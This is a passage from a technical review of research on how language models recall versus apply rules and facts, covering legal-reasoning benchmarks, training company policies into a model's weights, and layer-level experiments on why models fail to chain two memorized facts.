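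### Recall and application in legal tests

LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal tasks that Neel Guha and colleagues published in 2023, tests recall of legal rules separately from their application. In rule-recall tasks, a model has to state a rule from memory. In rule-conclusion tasks, it gives only the outcome for a set of facts, such as whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. In rule-application tasks, it has to explain how the rule leads to that outcome, and graders check that the explanation is free of errors and contains real inferences. The prompt for the hearsay task opens with a definition of hearsay, so a wrong outcome there is a failure to apply the definition. However, LegalBench scores recall and application on separate sets of questions, so it doesn't measure the gap in accuracy between them for the same rules.

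RuleArena, by Ruiwen Zhou and colleagues (2024), puts whole sets of regulations in the prompt. Its problems concern airline baggage fees, income tax and trades between basketball teams. The models of the time confused similar rules and made arithmetic errors even when they had found the right rules. Much stronger models have come out since, but two benchmarks from 2026 report some of the same weaknesses.

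### Five relevant rules among two hundred

In *RuleWeaver*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) began with 200 simple if-then rules taken from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and book summaries. They made each rule more complex in five rounds, for instance by adding a condition or turning the rule into its opposite. The last round could add an exception, a conflict with what the rule already required, or a clause that nothing may override. A language model then wrote 96 scenarios, each requiring five of the complex rules. The model under test received the scenario, a question and a pool of 200 rules, so it had to find and apply the rules but did not need to remember them.

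Eleven models took the test, with their reasoning modes switched off where possible. Another language model marked the answers against a list of criteria worth 100 points. GPT-5.5 scored highest when all five rules came from the same kind of source, with 53.8 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest when the sources were mixed, with 50.3.

Yu and colleagues sorted the mistakes into five types. An answer can contain several of them, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

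| Type of error | How it would look in the lamp case | All answers | Answers that cited all five rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | Overlooks the one-lamp bylaw | 72.2% | – |
| Misapplied rule | Cites the two-lamp rule but gets its conditions wrong | 54.9% | 65.6% |
| Mishandled exception or conflict | Reverses "unless moored" | 69.5% | 57.0% |
| Steps not connected | Establishes that the boat is class B, then doesn't use it | 86.7% | 74.9% |
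| Faulty final answer | Says "two" for the moored boat | 64.2% | 66.3% |

Models often missed a rule they had been given. Yet the roughly 290 answers that cited all five relevant rules had a wrong final answer about as often as the rest. Even if some of those 290 included the right five only because they cited many irrelevant rules too, finding the relevant rules was clearly not enough to get the final answer right.

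Exceptions were the hardest kind of modification. Models correctly applied 34.6% of the rules with an added exception, compared with 42.7% of those with an added conflict. The length of the chain affected scores more than the kind of modification did. The average score fell from 68.1 points when the longest chain of dependent steps had two steps to 40.0 with three and 31.2 with four. Scenarios in which one conclusion fed several later steps were no harder than the others. The difficulty was in using the result of one step to begin the next, as with Greenblatt's chains of facts.

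The irrelevant rules explain some of the failures. When Yu and colleagues removed them, one of the weaker models, MiniMax-M2.7, cited 84.8% of the relevant rules, up from 58.5%. Its score rose from 25.4 to 40.5 points, which is still low for a model given only the five rules it needs.

The point scores exaggerate how often the models reached a wrong decision. Of the 100 points, 38 are for breaking the question down, stating interim conclusions and following the expected chain of rules, and the models earned about 7.5 of these on average. A correct answer could therefore score badly if it didn't set out its steps. The share of answers that met the final-answer criterion, 36.3%, is a better guide to how often a user would have received the right decision. Human graders mostly ranked answers in the same order as the automatic marker, with a rank correlation of 0.81 for GPT-5.5, where 1 would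 be perfect agreement.

### Right decisions for incomplete reasons

A model can also reach the right decision after skipping part of the rule, as the sailing question shows. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using policy documents, contracts, administrative rules and the basketball trades from RuleArena. Every condition supplied the governing rules. In the easiest, the prompt held only the relevant rules and facts. The harder ones added misleadingly similar passages or more of the original document.

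Six open models answered 904 prompts 16 times each, with written reasoning. A language model extracted the claims from each piece of reasoning, and a program compared them with a reference. It checked that the reasoning:

- relied on the right rules for each condition,
- judged every required condition correctly,
- had evidence for those judgments,
- combined them in the way the rules prescribe.

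In one of their examples, a model rejects an insurance claim because the claimant missed the deadline. The insurer had waived the deadline, but the rejection was still correct because the policy didn't cover the loss. A test that checks only the decision would mark this answer correct, but the same model would wrongly reject a covered claim with the same waiver.

On average, the six models decided correctly 69.4% of the time, but 40.2% of their correct decisions had incomplete or inconsistent grounds. That share ranged from 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to 24.8% for Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate model. The most common failure was not using the required rules, and 35.9% of the incomplete answers failed at least two of the four checks. Telling the models to cover every condition, rule and exception lowered the 40.2% average by only about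 one or two percentage points.

The standard is stricter than logic requires. "The Marrow is moored, so the two-lamp rule doesn't apply" gives a sufficient reason without mentioning the vessel's class, but the program would mark the grounds as incomplete if the reference also required the class. The 40.2% can therefore include right decisions supported by valid reasoning as well as those reached by bad reasoning. Dropping the check on how the judgments were combined, which includes whether they were all present, lowered the figure only to 35.7%, so short but valid arguments probably account for a modest part of it.

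A user also can't easily hand the checking to another model. Zhao and colleagues in effect gave 18 existing evaluators pairs of correct answers and measured how often each one rated the answer with complete grounds above the one without. The best evaluator did so 57.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A small model they trained for the purpose reached 69.2%.

### A rulebook the model half remembers

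RuleWeaver and RGDT-Bench do not test whether a model can recall the rules. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (Dahl and Martínez, 2026) does, and it compares the same model on the same test items with and without the rules. The *Bluebook* is a manual of more than 500 pages that prescribes how American lawyers cite cases, statutes and almost everything else. Dahl and Martínez gave six models complete and accurate details of a source and asked them to write the citation. The main test did not supply the rulebook, so the models had to rely on what they had learned about it in training.

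The models averaged 42.6% on 914 citation tasks, and Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 51.3%. The averages give more weight to the kinds of source that law reviews cite most often. An answer had to match the expected citation exactly, including italics and small capitals, except for stray spaces and final periods.

Without the *Bluebook* in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42.2% with reasoning off and 47.5% with a medium amount of reasoning. With the relevant pages in the prompt, it scored 63.1% with reasoning off, and turning reasoning on brought another modest gain.

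The results varied greatly with the type of source:

| Type of citation | Six models, no rulebook | GPT-5.6 Sol, no rulebook | GPT-5.6 Sol, rules in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed federal statutes | 60.2% | 44.7% | 72.9% |
| Short forms of statutes | 57.4% | 57.4% | 59.0% |
| Cases, basic form | 52.7% | 50.9% | 69.1% |
| Legislative documents | 49.2% | 32.6% | 79.1% |
| Printed state statutes | 46.6% | 33.3% | 62.3% |
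| Books, articles and other secondary sources | 43.6% | 34.7% | 64.7% |
| Administrative law | 39.3% | 40.5% | 42.9% |
| Electronic statutes | 6.6% | 10.5% | 10.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed 57.8% of the tasks without the rules and 36.9% with them, so supplying the rules removed a little over a third of its failures. That fraction is probably too high an estimate of how much missing or faulty memory contributed, because the excerpts also contained well-formatted examples that the model could imitate without applying any rule. In the remaining failures, the model had the rules in its prompt and didn't have to remember them, though it still had to find the right provisions in excerpts of between 17,000 and 67,000 tokens.

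Legislative documents and electronic statutes show the two kinds of failure most clearly. Supplying the rules more than doubled the score for legislative documents, so much of the problem there was memory, but it made no difference for electronic statutes. Citations to electronic statutes have to state how up to date the database is, down to the chapter and session of the legislature, and abbreviate nearly every word.

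Exact matching may make the models look less competent than they would to someone reading their citations. On citations from law-review footnotes, GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning and no rulebook scored 25.3%, but 64.5% when typeface was ignored. Many of its errors were missing small capitals. The rest were wrong in substance, and some mistakes across the six models were serious, such as inventing a reporter reference for an unpublished case.

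Dahl and Martínez then wrote a conventional program to apply the rules. The models only had to fill in a structured record of each source from its description, and the program turned that record into a citation. The six models' average score rose from 42.6% to 75.0%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 85.5%. The program made no errors on the benchmark it was developed with and got 98.2% of a fresh set right, so most of the remaining errors came from how the models read the descriptions.

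The program does the same job as the database engine in the boat example. If the lamp rule had such a program, the model would only have to supply the facts that the Marrow is a lugger and is moored. This approach works for the *Bluebook* because its rules are explicit and its cases are easy to put into fields. It would help less with a rule that requires "reasonable care".

### Training with the statute in view

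The *Bluebook* models learned their rules incidentally, from general training text. A company that wants a model to know the company's regulations would have to train it on them deliberately, and what the model learns then depends on how the training data presents them.

Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B to argue legal questions, always with the relevant Canadian statute in the prompt. They then tested it on statutes that were not in the training data. They could not trace 19.5% of the model's quotations to the text when the statute was in the prompt, and this rose to 83.2% when it was not. The model quoted nearly as often without the statute (1.4 quotations per answer, compared with 1.8), so it had learned to include quotations in legal answers even when it had no text to quote from.

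This experiment shows that a model fine-tuned to use supplied rules still needs them supplied. It doesn't test whether a model can apply statutes stored in its weights, because the model could not have stored the test statutes during training.

### Training memory and application separately

In *LegalOne*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Chinese legal models from Qwen3 that are meant to work without the statutes in the prompt. They first trained the models on about 100 billion tokens of text, 60% of it legal, then fine-tuned them on worked answers. A larger model produced these answers by analysing court cases with the relevant statutes provided. The researchers then had its reasoning rewritten to remove every mention of reference material, so that it read as if the model had already known the law.

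The final phase was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. It consisted of five tasks, and the first two separate memory from application:

| | Statute memorization | Statute application |
|---|---|---|
| The model receives | The name of a statute or the number of an article | The facts of a case |
| The model has to write | The text of the provision | All the provisions that apply |
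| The reward measures | Word overlap with the real text | How many of the right provisions it lists, and how few wrong ones |
| Maximum length | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |

Memorization comes first because an error in the remembered text would carry through every later step. The other three tasks are answering multiple-choice questions about cases, predicting judgments, and drafting legal documents.

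The rewards for both tasks barely penalize errors that reverse the meaning of an exception. In the application task, a provision counts as correct if its overlap score with the real text is above 0.5. "Class B vessels must carry two lamps after dusk if moored" shares ten of its eleven words with the real bylaw but means the opposite. It would count as correct in the application task and earn nearly full reward in the memorization task.

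Li and colleagues measured how much each training phase improved the model, but not how much each task did. On JEC-QA, a set of questions from China's legal qualification exam, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 52.6% after fine-tuning alone, 56.4% when training on the large body of legal text came first, and 62.4% when reinforcement learning was added. They measured the last gain of six points with all five tasks together, so it could have come entirely from one of them, such as the case questions, which resemble the exam.

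The exam results are weak evidence that the training as a whole helped with application. JEC-QA contains both questions about legal knowledge and questions that require analysing a case. The ordinary Qwen3-8B scored 48.4% on the first kind and 40.8% on the second, while LegalOne scored 63.2% and 61.5%. The difference shrank from about eight points to about two. But the two kinds of question don't test the same provisions, so this difference is not an accuracy gap in the strict sense, and either kind may be easier for reasons unrelated to inference.

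*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gain for a model of the same size. Training on 2.7 million worked examples from Chinese judgments, followed by reinforcement learning, raised Qwen3-8B's score for applying statutory provisions from 0.315 to 0.689. Courts cite the same articles repeatedly, so the model had seen common articles applied to many different facts during training. Its higher score is therefore little evidence of how well it would apply a new bylaw that nobody has yet applied.

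### A policy in the weights against the same policy in the prompt

The most useful comparison would test the same new cases with the rules stored in the weights and with the rules written in the prompt. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. Companies that use language models for customer service often put a long policy document in every prompt, which is expensive, and the researchers wanted to remove it. They worked with detailed business procedures, whereas the best-known earlier work of this kind, OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024), trained models on general safety rules.

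They generated artificial policies and controlled how deeply the conditions were nested. A nesting depth of three means rules of the form "if the customer is a member, then if the booking is international, then if …". In the tests below, each policy defined five tasks, and a task counted as done only if the model got all five of its required values right. The models wrote out their reasoning in every experimental condition.

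The researchers trained the models in two ways. In the simpler one, a model saw up to 30,000 worked cases with a short identifier in place of the policy. The fuller method first trained it on text generated from the policy, which included paraphrases, questions and answers about the rules, and many invented cases that turned on the complicated conditions. The results with 30,000 worked cases were:

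| Model | Nesting depth | Untrained, policy in prompt | Trained on worked cases, no policy in prompt | Trained on policy text and worked cases, no policy in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1 | 82% | 78% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 53% | 36% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | 7% | 98% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 | 1% | 52% | 85% |

Qwen3-32B did almost as well with a stored policy as with one in the prompt when the rules were simple, but clearly worse when they were deeply nested. The fuller training closed about two thirds of that difference. All the scores look low because each success requires five correct values. If errors are independent, a 53% success rate means each value is right 88% of the time, and 47% means 86%.

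Qwen2.5-32B showed the opposite pattern, rising from 1% with the policy in its prompt to 85% with the policy in its weights, but this jump can't be credited to the location of the rules without a further control. The model could hardly do the tasks with the policy in its prompt, even at the lowest depth, and the thousands of worked cases used in training also taught it how to do them, including how to use the tools and lay out the steps. Separating that effect from the effect of storing the policy would require training a model on the same worked cases with the policy left in the prompt.

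The worked cases also limit what we can conclude from the Qwen3 results. The test cases were new, but they came from the same generator as the training cases and involved the same tasks. A model could learn from 30,000 examples which values go with which circumstances without storing the rule in a form it could state.

Liu and colleagues conclude that training on worked cases tends to hard-code solutions. They asked Qwen3-32B questions about the policy itself. The untrained model, with the policy in the prompt, scored 76 out of 100. The model trained only on worked cases scored zero, although it completed 36% of the hardest tasks. With the fuller training, the score on questions about the policy fell from 59 to 13 as the number of worked cases rose from 1,000 to 30,000, while success on the tasks rose from 16% to 47%. Scores on a general test of following instructions hardly changed, which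 suggests that the models had not simply lost the habit of answering ordinary questions.

Here, a model could use rules it couldn't state, which is the reverse of the usual pattern in fine-tuning experiments, where a model can state a fact but can't use it. Anyone who relies on a model that can't state its rules will have trouble finding out which version of a rule it is following.

The trained model also struggled when the policy changed. When the prompt overrode some of the trained rules, the untrained Qwen3-32B completed 53% of the tasks, compared with 25% after the fuller training and none after training on worked cases alone. When the prompt replaced the policy entirely, the model completed 5% even after the fuller training. A port that revises its bylaws every year would have to retrain its model each time or accept that the old rules will interfere with the new ones.

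On τ-bench, a more realistic test with an existing customer-service policy, Qwen3-32B completed 27.0% of the tasks with the policy in the prompt, 23.5% after training on worked cases and 28.7% after the fuller training. These percentages match 31, 27 and 33 successes out of 115, so the apparent advantage of the stored policy over the prompted one is two tasks. All the results come from single training runs.

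### Putting the text back

A model trained on a policy can also be given the policy's text in its prompt. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (2025) tests this with policies about images and tool use. With the text in its prompt, the untrained model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored only 21.5 on the tool policies. The model trained with the paper's three-stage method still scored higher when the text was put back in the prompt. The training had evidently taught the model something about following these policies that reading them didn't.

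None of these studies trains a model on only the text of the rules and then tests it on new cases both with and without that text. This comparison would be the most informative one for a company that has a manual but no archive of decisions. The closest studies suggest that models learn much of what they need from worked cases, so the range of cases matters. *Internalized Experience* (2026), which trains task rules into models using invented worlds, planning problems and computer code, reports that models trained on cases of a single depth tend to do better at that depth than at others. A model trained only on cases that need one bylaw may therefore do poorly on the case of the moored Marrow, which needs two.

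*Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 200 rules, each written as a formula, a description in words and a worked instance, and finds that existing editing methods often change one form without changing the others. After such an edit, a model might state that class B vessels carry three lamps but still answer "two" when asked about the Marrow, a class B vessel. The paper traces the three forms to different layers of the network and reports that editing those layers separately makes the changes more consistent.

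## Where a fact is stored in the network and why inference may not reach it

A model that can recall two facts but can't combine them has both facts in its weights. To answer directly, it has to finish both lookups by the last layer, so it may matter which layers can look up each fact and what form the first result is in when the second lookup begins.

### One question through the layers

A model with 32 layers has 32 steps to find the next word of "The town where the owner of the Marrow lives is". In the lower layers, the hidden state at "Marrow" has to come to represent the owner, Ines Tarn. Attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, then has to carry this to the final token, "is", and the remaining layers have to look up her town. If the network identifies Ines Tarn only at layer 25 but can look up people's towns only in layers 5 to 20, it can't reach the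 answer.

This account comes from *Hopping Too Late* by Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), who gave six open models two-hop questions about real facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To find out what a hidden state represented, they copied it into a placeholder in a second prompt that led the model to name and describe an entity, then read the output. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity (John Lennon in this example) first became readable at layer 8.9 on average. Information from that part of the question began to reach the final token at about layer 10.2, and the answer became readable there at layer 13.5.

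The order was different when the model answered correctly about each fact separately but got the combined question wrong. On average, the bridge entity became readable later than in the right answers, at layer 11.9, and information began to reach the final token earlier, at layer 7.5. Information was therefore already reaching the final token before the performer's identity became readable. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, however, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the wrong answers than in the right ones.

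Biran and colleagues then reran the failed questions, copying the hidden state of one token from a higher layer into a lower one so that the layers in between could process it again. For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so these percentages are upper limits on what using the same pair for every question could achieve.

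A model may not always retrieve the bridge entity before the answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. In four-hop questions, Llama's answer was readable at the final token by layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity was not readable at the subject until layer 5.6. They suggest that a model recalls many related items at once and selects among them later. Because these questions are about real facts, an early answer could also come from a shortcut. They found no such inversion in two-hop questions, so their result limits the account for questions with more hops but does not contradict it for questions like the one about the Marrow.

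Knowledge editing gives a more direct test because the researcher chooses the layer that receives the new fact. If order matters, the first fact should work best in a low layer and the second in a high one. He and colleagues edited GPT-J at several depths. The table adds the score that perfect combination would give:

| Fact edited | Layer edited | Edited fact recalled | Score with perfect combination | Actual two-hop score |
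|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 92.5% | 84% | 28.3% |
| First | 20 | 31.7% | 29% | 3.3% |
| Second | 5 | 79.7% | 60% | 3.9% |
| Second | 20 | 28.1% | 22% | 10.0% |

Edits to high layers made the new fact much harder to recall when the question was reworded. This explains part of the drop in the two-hop score for the first fact, but it can't explain the rise for the second. Moving the second fact's edit from layer 5 to layer 20 lowered recall by about two thirds but more than doubled the two-hop score.

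However, when the second fact in a question has been edited, the right answer is the newly written one. He and colleagues found that edited models tend to give the new answer whatever the question, so some of these successes may not involve the first fact. The same problem affects their remedy, which writes one fact into six layers at once. It raised the average two-hop score from 16.1% to 31.6%, but the edited models also gave the new answer to many questions about other subjects, and their writing became repetitive.

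### Copying a hidden state within a fine-tuned model

Dai and colleagues looked for a similar problem in models fine-tuned on new facts. They taught each of six models 1,000 facts at a time from a biomedical or an academic database, using LoRA and 50 passes over the data. The tests were the chaining and intersection questions described earlier. For a chaining question such as "Which drug targets the genes or proteins that are expressed in embryo?", their method works as follows:

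1. Run the question and save the hidden states for the entity it names, "embryo", at one layer.
2. Run the same question again and overwrite the states for "embryo" at another layer with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and check the answer.
4. Repeat for every pair of layers.

The copy brings in nothing from outside. It only moves something that the network has already computed. If the answer then comes out right, the network had the information it needed in some layer but wasn't using it. These are some of the results:

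| Model and database | Recall | Chaining | Chaining, best copy | Intersection | Intersection, best copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, biomedical | 99.8% | 7.8% | 44.0% | 79.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, biomedical | 99.6% | 12.4% | 50.4% | 77.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedical | 98.6% | 18.2% | 45.8% | 79.5% | 92.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, academic | 98.2% | 6.8% | 31.0% | 97.6% | 99.4% |
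| Llama 3.1 8B, academic | 97.5% | 7.2% | 22.2% | 98.2% | 99.4% |

The best copy at least doubled the chaining score in every model on both databases. Intersection scores had much less room to improve. Neither a larger model nor a different amount of data solved the problem. With 100 to 10,000 facts, recall stayed at 98% or more and chaining stayed between 8% and 18%.

The most effective copies went into the middle layers from both late and early layers. Copies from late layers fit the idea that the network finishes the first lookup too late, but copies from early layers don't, because the useful state was already there early on and the layers in between had made it less useful. Dai and colleagues therefore describe the problem as a misalignment between where the network stores a fact and where it computes with facts, and they place that computation in the middle layers.

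They also followed this process during training, in runs that taught only the facts behind one question. Llama 3.1 8B eventually learned to answer the chaining question in 26 runs. At the epoch when the model first recalled its facts, at least one copy already restored the answer fully in 73% of these runs, while the model could answer without a copy in 12%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 63% and 5% over 43 runs. As training continued, copying worked between more and more pairs of layers, until the model needed no copy. Working pairs also appeared in the runs that never succeeded, but they stopped spreading while the model still needed a copy.

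### Why learning stalls

The spread may stop because the training examples barely change the model once it has learned them. As in the table of next-token scores used earlier to explain the reversal curse, training on an example raises the score of its correct answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. The increase is 500 times smaller at p = 0.999 than at p = 0.5. A model that recalls its facts with near certainty has a loss near zero and gets almost no training signal from them, even if it answers every chaining question wrong.

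The size of the signal is probably only part of the explanation. Dai and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimizer that scales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so small gradients don't necessarily lead to equally small updates. The content of the signal also matters. All the training examples are recall questions, so any remaining gradient pushes the model toward better recall, and training would make a fact available to the middle layers only by accident.

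Their remedy adds a reason to make that change. During training on the recall questions, a second loss term pulls the hidden state of the named entity in a middle layer towards its own state in a later one:

L = L_answer + λ · (1/|T|) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(middle) − hᵢ(late)‖² / ‖hᵢ(late)‖²

The sum runs over the tokens T of the entity's name, and hᵢ is the hidden state of token i. The middle layer is halfway up the network and the late one three quarters of the way up. The training treats the late state as fixed, so only the middle one moves. Dividing by the size of the late state keeps the weight λ comparable across models. Dai and colleagues call the method layer-wise representation self-distillation, and it requires no chaining questions in training and no copying afterwards. It gave these chaining scores on biomedical facts, averaged over three runs:

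| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5% | 11.6% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.9% | 9.5% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.2% | 14.8% | 15.7% |

The scores nearly doubled for the Qwen models and rose by about a fifth for the Llama models, while recall stayed at about 98% or more. The scores also kept rising after the models had memorized the facts, when ordinary fine-tuning no longer helped. Both values of λ beat ordinary fine-tuning in all 12 paired comparisons, but the models still got more than 80% of the chaining questions wrong.

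On the chaining questions, the training cut the relative distance between the two layers' states from between 0.34 and 0.71 to about 0.001, almost closing the gap as intended. If that gap were the main obstacle, closing it should have brought Qwen2.5-3B much nearer to the 54.2% it reached with the best copy. Each question may need a different pair of layers. Pilot runs also left it unclear which layer should be pulled towards the other. Pulling layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B towards layer 11 raised its score to 15.9%, and pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 raised it to 15.3%.

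### How much the copies prove

The 50.4% for Qwen2.5-7B is the share of questions for which at least one pair of layers gives the right answer, so choosing which copy to use requires already knowing that answer. The model has 28 layers and therefore 756 ordered pairs of different layers. If each copy independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the right answer by accident, about half of all questions would pass. Neighboring pairs behave alike, so the true rate of accidental passes must be much lower, but the calculation shows why this method needs a control.

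As a control, Dai and colleagues copied in the state of an entity from an unrelated question. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's chaining score by 7 points, from 12.4% to 19.4%, so merely disturbing the network sometimes helps. Copying the model's own states from the same question raised the score by 38 points. However, the control copied each state only into the layer it came from, so it had at most 28 attempts per question, while the main test had hundreds. The difference would probably be smaller with equal numbers of attempts. On intersection questions, the unrelated states raised the score by nearly 12 points, compared with 18 for the best copy, so those results provide little evidence about misplaced facts.

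Other checks make it unlikely that the chaining result is only luck. In about 500 runs where Qwen2.5-7B had memorized its facts but never learned to chain them, copying at the named entity scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.14 at a random token. Dai and colleagues also copied the entity's state from the recall question about the first fact into the chaining question. Largely the same pairs of layers worked as before, with a correlation of 0.80, so the useful state already existed when the model was only recalling the fact.

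Balesni and colleagues tried putting the facts in the right order, but the models' direct answers stayed at chance, which suggests that the order of storage is not the whole problem. One possible reason is that the network represents Ines Tarn differently when it reads her name than when it works out that she owns the Marrow. Wang and Sun proposed this inconsistency to explain failed reversals.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, measured such a mismatch in knowledge editing. Shi fine-tuned models on changed facts about real people, such as a new citizenship in Japan, then asked questions that also required a second fact, such as who the head of state of that person's country is. The models recalled nearly all the new facts and could usually recall the second fact from pretraining. But Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered only 30% of these two-hop questions after fine-tuning,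 compared with 54% of the same questions about the original facts.

After fine-tuning, the hidden state at layer 24 for the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of the questions, up from 23% before. Shi then replaced that state with the one the original model has when it reads a sentence naming the new country, such as "This is about Japan". On questions phrased as sentences to complete, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to about 55%, from between 21% and 28% depending on the training method. Using the old country or an unrelated one instead gave at most 20%.

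This control is stronger than the one with unrelated facts because the right and wrong entities go into the same place in the network. But since Shi supplied the correct bridge entity from outside, the experiment shows only that the second lookup works when it gets the right input, not that the fine-tuned model already had that input in another layer.

Shi used the finding to design a training method similar to that of Dai and colleagues but with a different target. It moves the phrase's state closer to the state the original model has when it reads the new entity's name. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of the two-hop questions, more than it had managed with its original facts. In Shi's comparison, the method of Dai and colleagues scored 23%, below ordinary fine-tuning, and damaged the model's knowledge of unrelated facts. The gains that Dai and colleagues' method made on biomedical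 questions therefore don't carry over to every kind of new fact.

The 71% also comes only from questions that led from a new fact to an old one through a familiar bridge entity. Even ordinary fine-tuning sometimes succeeds on such questions, as with Nadia's favorite language and its creator. In the boat register, Ines Tarn is as new to the model as her boat, so there is no earlier representation of her to aim for.

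### When higher layers have never used the second fact

Zhang and colleagues give a different reason for the failure on two new facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 symbolic facts about 2,000 entities. For 95% of the facts, the training data could also contain two-hop combinations, and there were 273,600 of these. The model saw the other 5% only as single facts. That gives the four tests reported earlier. The last column shows a modified network described below:

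| First fact practised in combinations | Second fact practised in combinations | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| No | Yes | Over 80% | 97% |
| Yes | No | About 0% | 97% |
| No | No | About 0% | 84% |

A hypothetical small network of this kind that has learned the boat register illustrates why success in the standard network depends almost entirely on the second fact. When it trains on "Ines Tarn lives in Port Sele", her name is in the text, so the lower layers can find the town and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. When the question is where the Marrow's owner lives, the lower layers find Ines Tarn, and the upper layers have to look up her town. They never had to do this in training, because the lower layers had always found the town already.

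Zhang and colleagues tested this in two ways. In one test, they used a linear formula to predict the final hidden state from the state at layer 5. The formula worked almost perfectly for single facts, as one would expect if the upper layers only convert an answer into an output, but much worse for two-hop questions. In the other test, they blocked attention to the token that carried the known entity. Blocking it in layers 6 to 8 hardly affected accuracy on single facts but reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero. Blocking it in the lower layers had the opposite effect.

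The first fact matters less because the network learns to represent an entity the same way whichever fact leads to it. Zhang and colleagues replaced the bridge entity's hidden state with the same entity's hidden state from another fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later, the model still answered correctly if the replacement came from a fact it had practised in combinations, and at about the same time it began to answer new combinations of practised facts. Later still, replacements from facts it had seen only on their own also worked, and accuracy rose on questions whose first fact had not been practised in combinations.

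In the strongest test, they trained only the upper layers of the finished network on the unpractised facts, supplying each entity and relation as hidden states instead of words. This training included no two-hop questions about those facts, but accuracy rose substantially on both tests that the network had failed. The extra training took 7,750 steps, after 3.5 million steps of ordinary training. The network had evidently lacked a way for its upper layers to look up those facts.

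This explanation fits Karmim and colleagues' results for people who never appeared in a combined sentence. It also fits Shi's results, where the second facts were old, so the model could already use them, and correcting the bridge entity's representation was enough. With two new facts, the explanation implies that this correction would fail, because the upper layers would receive a correct representation of Ines Tarn but could not retrieve her town from it.

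A large pretrained model may not divide the work between its layers as neatly as an eight-layer one. The small network also had about seven combined questions per fact. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which such a network needed a ratio of at least about 5.4 to learn to combine even its practised facts. A natural two-hop dataset has a ratio of about 0.5, so their results describe what happens under favorable conditions.

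### Using the same layers twice

If only the lower layers can look up a fact, the network could send its intermediate result back through them. Zhang and colleagues did this by making the top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four, so that the network runs the same layers twice. These layers receive words on the first pass and hidden states on the second, and training forces them to handle both.

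The looped network answered 97% of the questions with an unpractised second fact and 84% of those with two unpractised facts. The cosine similarity between the bridge entity's state at layer 5 and the state that the entity's own name produced at layer 1 was about zero in the standard network and 0.81 in the looped network. The looped network's second pass could therefore process an entity inferred in the first pass much as if its name had been in the question.

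The improvement was smaller in other settings. A looped network built like Llama scored 54% on symbolic questions with two unpractised facts. On real facts from Wikidata, the two designs scored 66% and 62%. Zhang and colleagues built the Wikidata set around 100 well-connected people so that it would contain enough combinations. Depth also affected the results. A looped network with four layers reached only about 10% on the symbolic version.

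*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) uses a similar set of symbolic facts and a four-layer network that can run up to eight times. It also reports that reusing the layers allows the network to combine facts that were never combined in training. But in *DiscoLoop* (2026), a looped network failed on many new combinations even though it had learned all the single facts and had the bridge entity available before the second pass. Since every layer was available again for the second lookup, the place where the fact was stored can't explain those failures. *DiscoLoop* suggests that they occur because the intermediate state doesn't resemble a word closely enough, which is again a problem of form.

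Other changes to the network have helped less. *Physics of Language Models* describes several designs that mix attention with recurrent layers, which keep a running summary of the text. None of them made two-hop reasoning reliable, even with all the facts in the prompt.

The results on looped networks are consistent with Subramani's suspicion about GPT-6 Astra's repeated layers but don't confirm it. Zhang and colleagues trained their networks with loops from the start, so it is still unknown whether someone could add a loop to an existing model and then teach it a register of boats.

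### Facts that support new learning and facts that don't

The experiments so far tested what happens to a new fact after training. Mehri and Schütze asked which of a model's old facts help it learn new ones. They call a fact active if it helps in this way and inert if the model can only recall it.

To measure this, the researchers built new relations out of familiar ones. A model has already learned which continent a place is in, so they gave each continent an arbitrary animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia. They fine-tuned the model on statements about individual places, for instance that the emblem of Italy in a certain novel shows a crab, and never mentioned continents. They then asked for the emblems of places left out of training, such as Munich. The model can give the right animal only if it connects the emblems with something it had already learned about the places.

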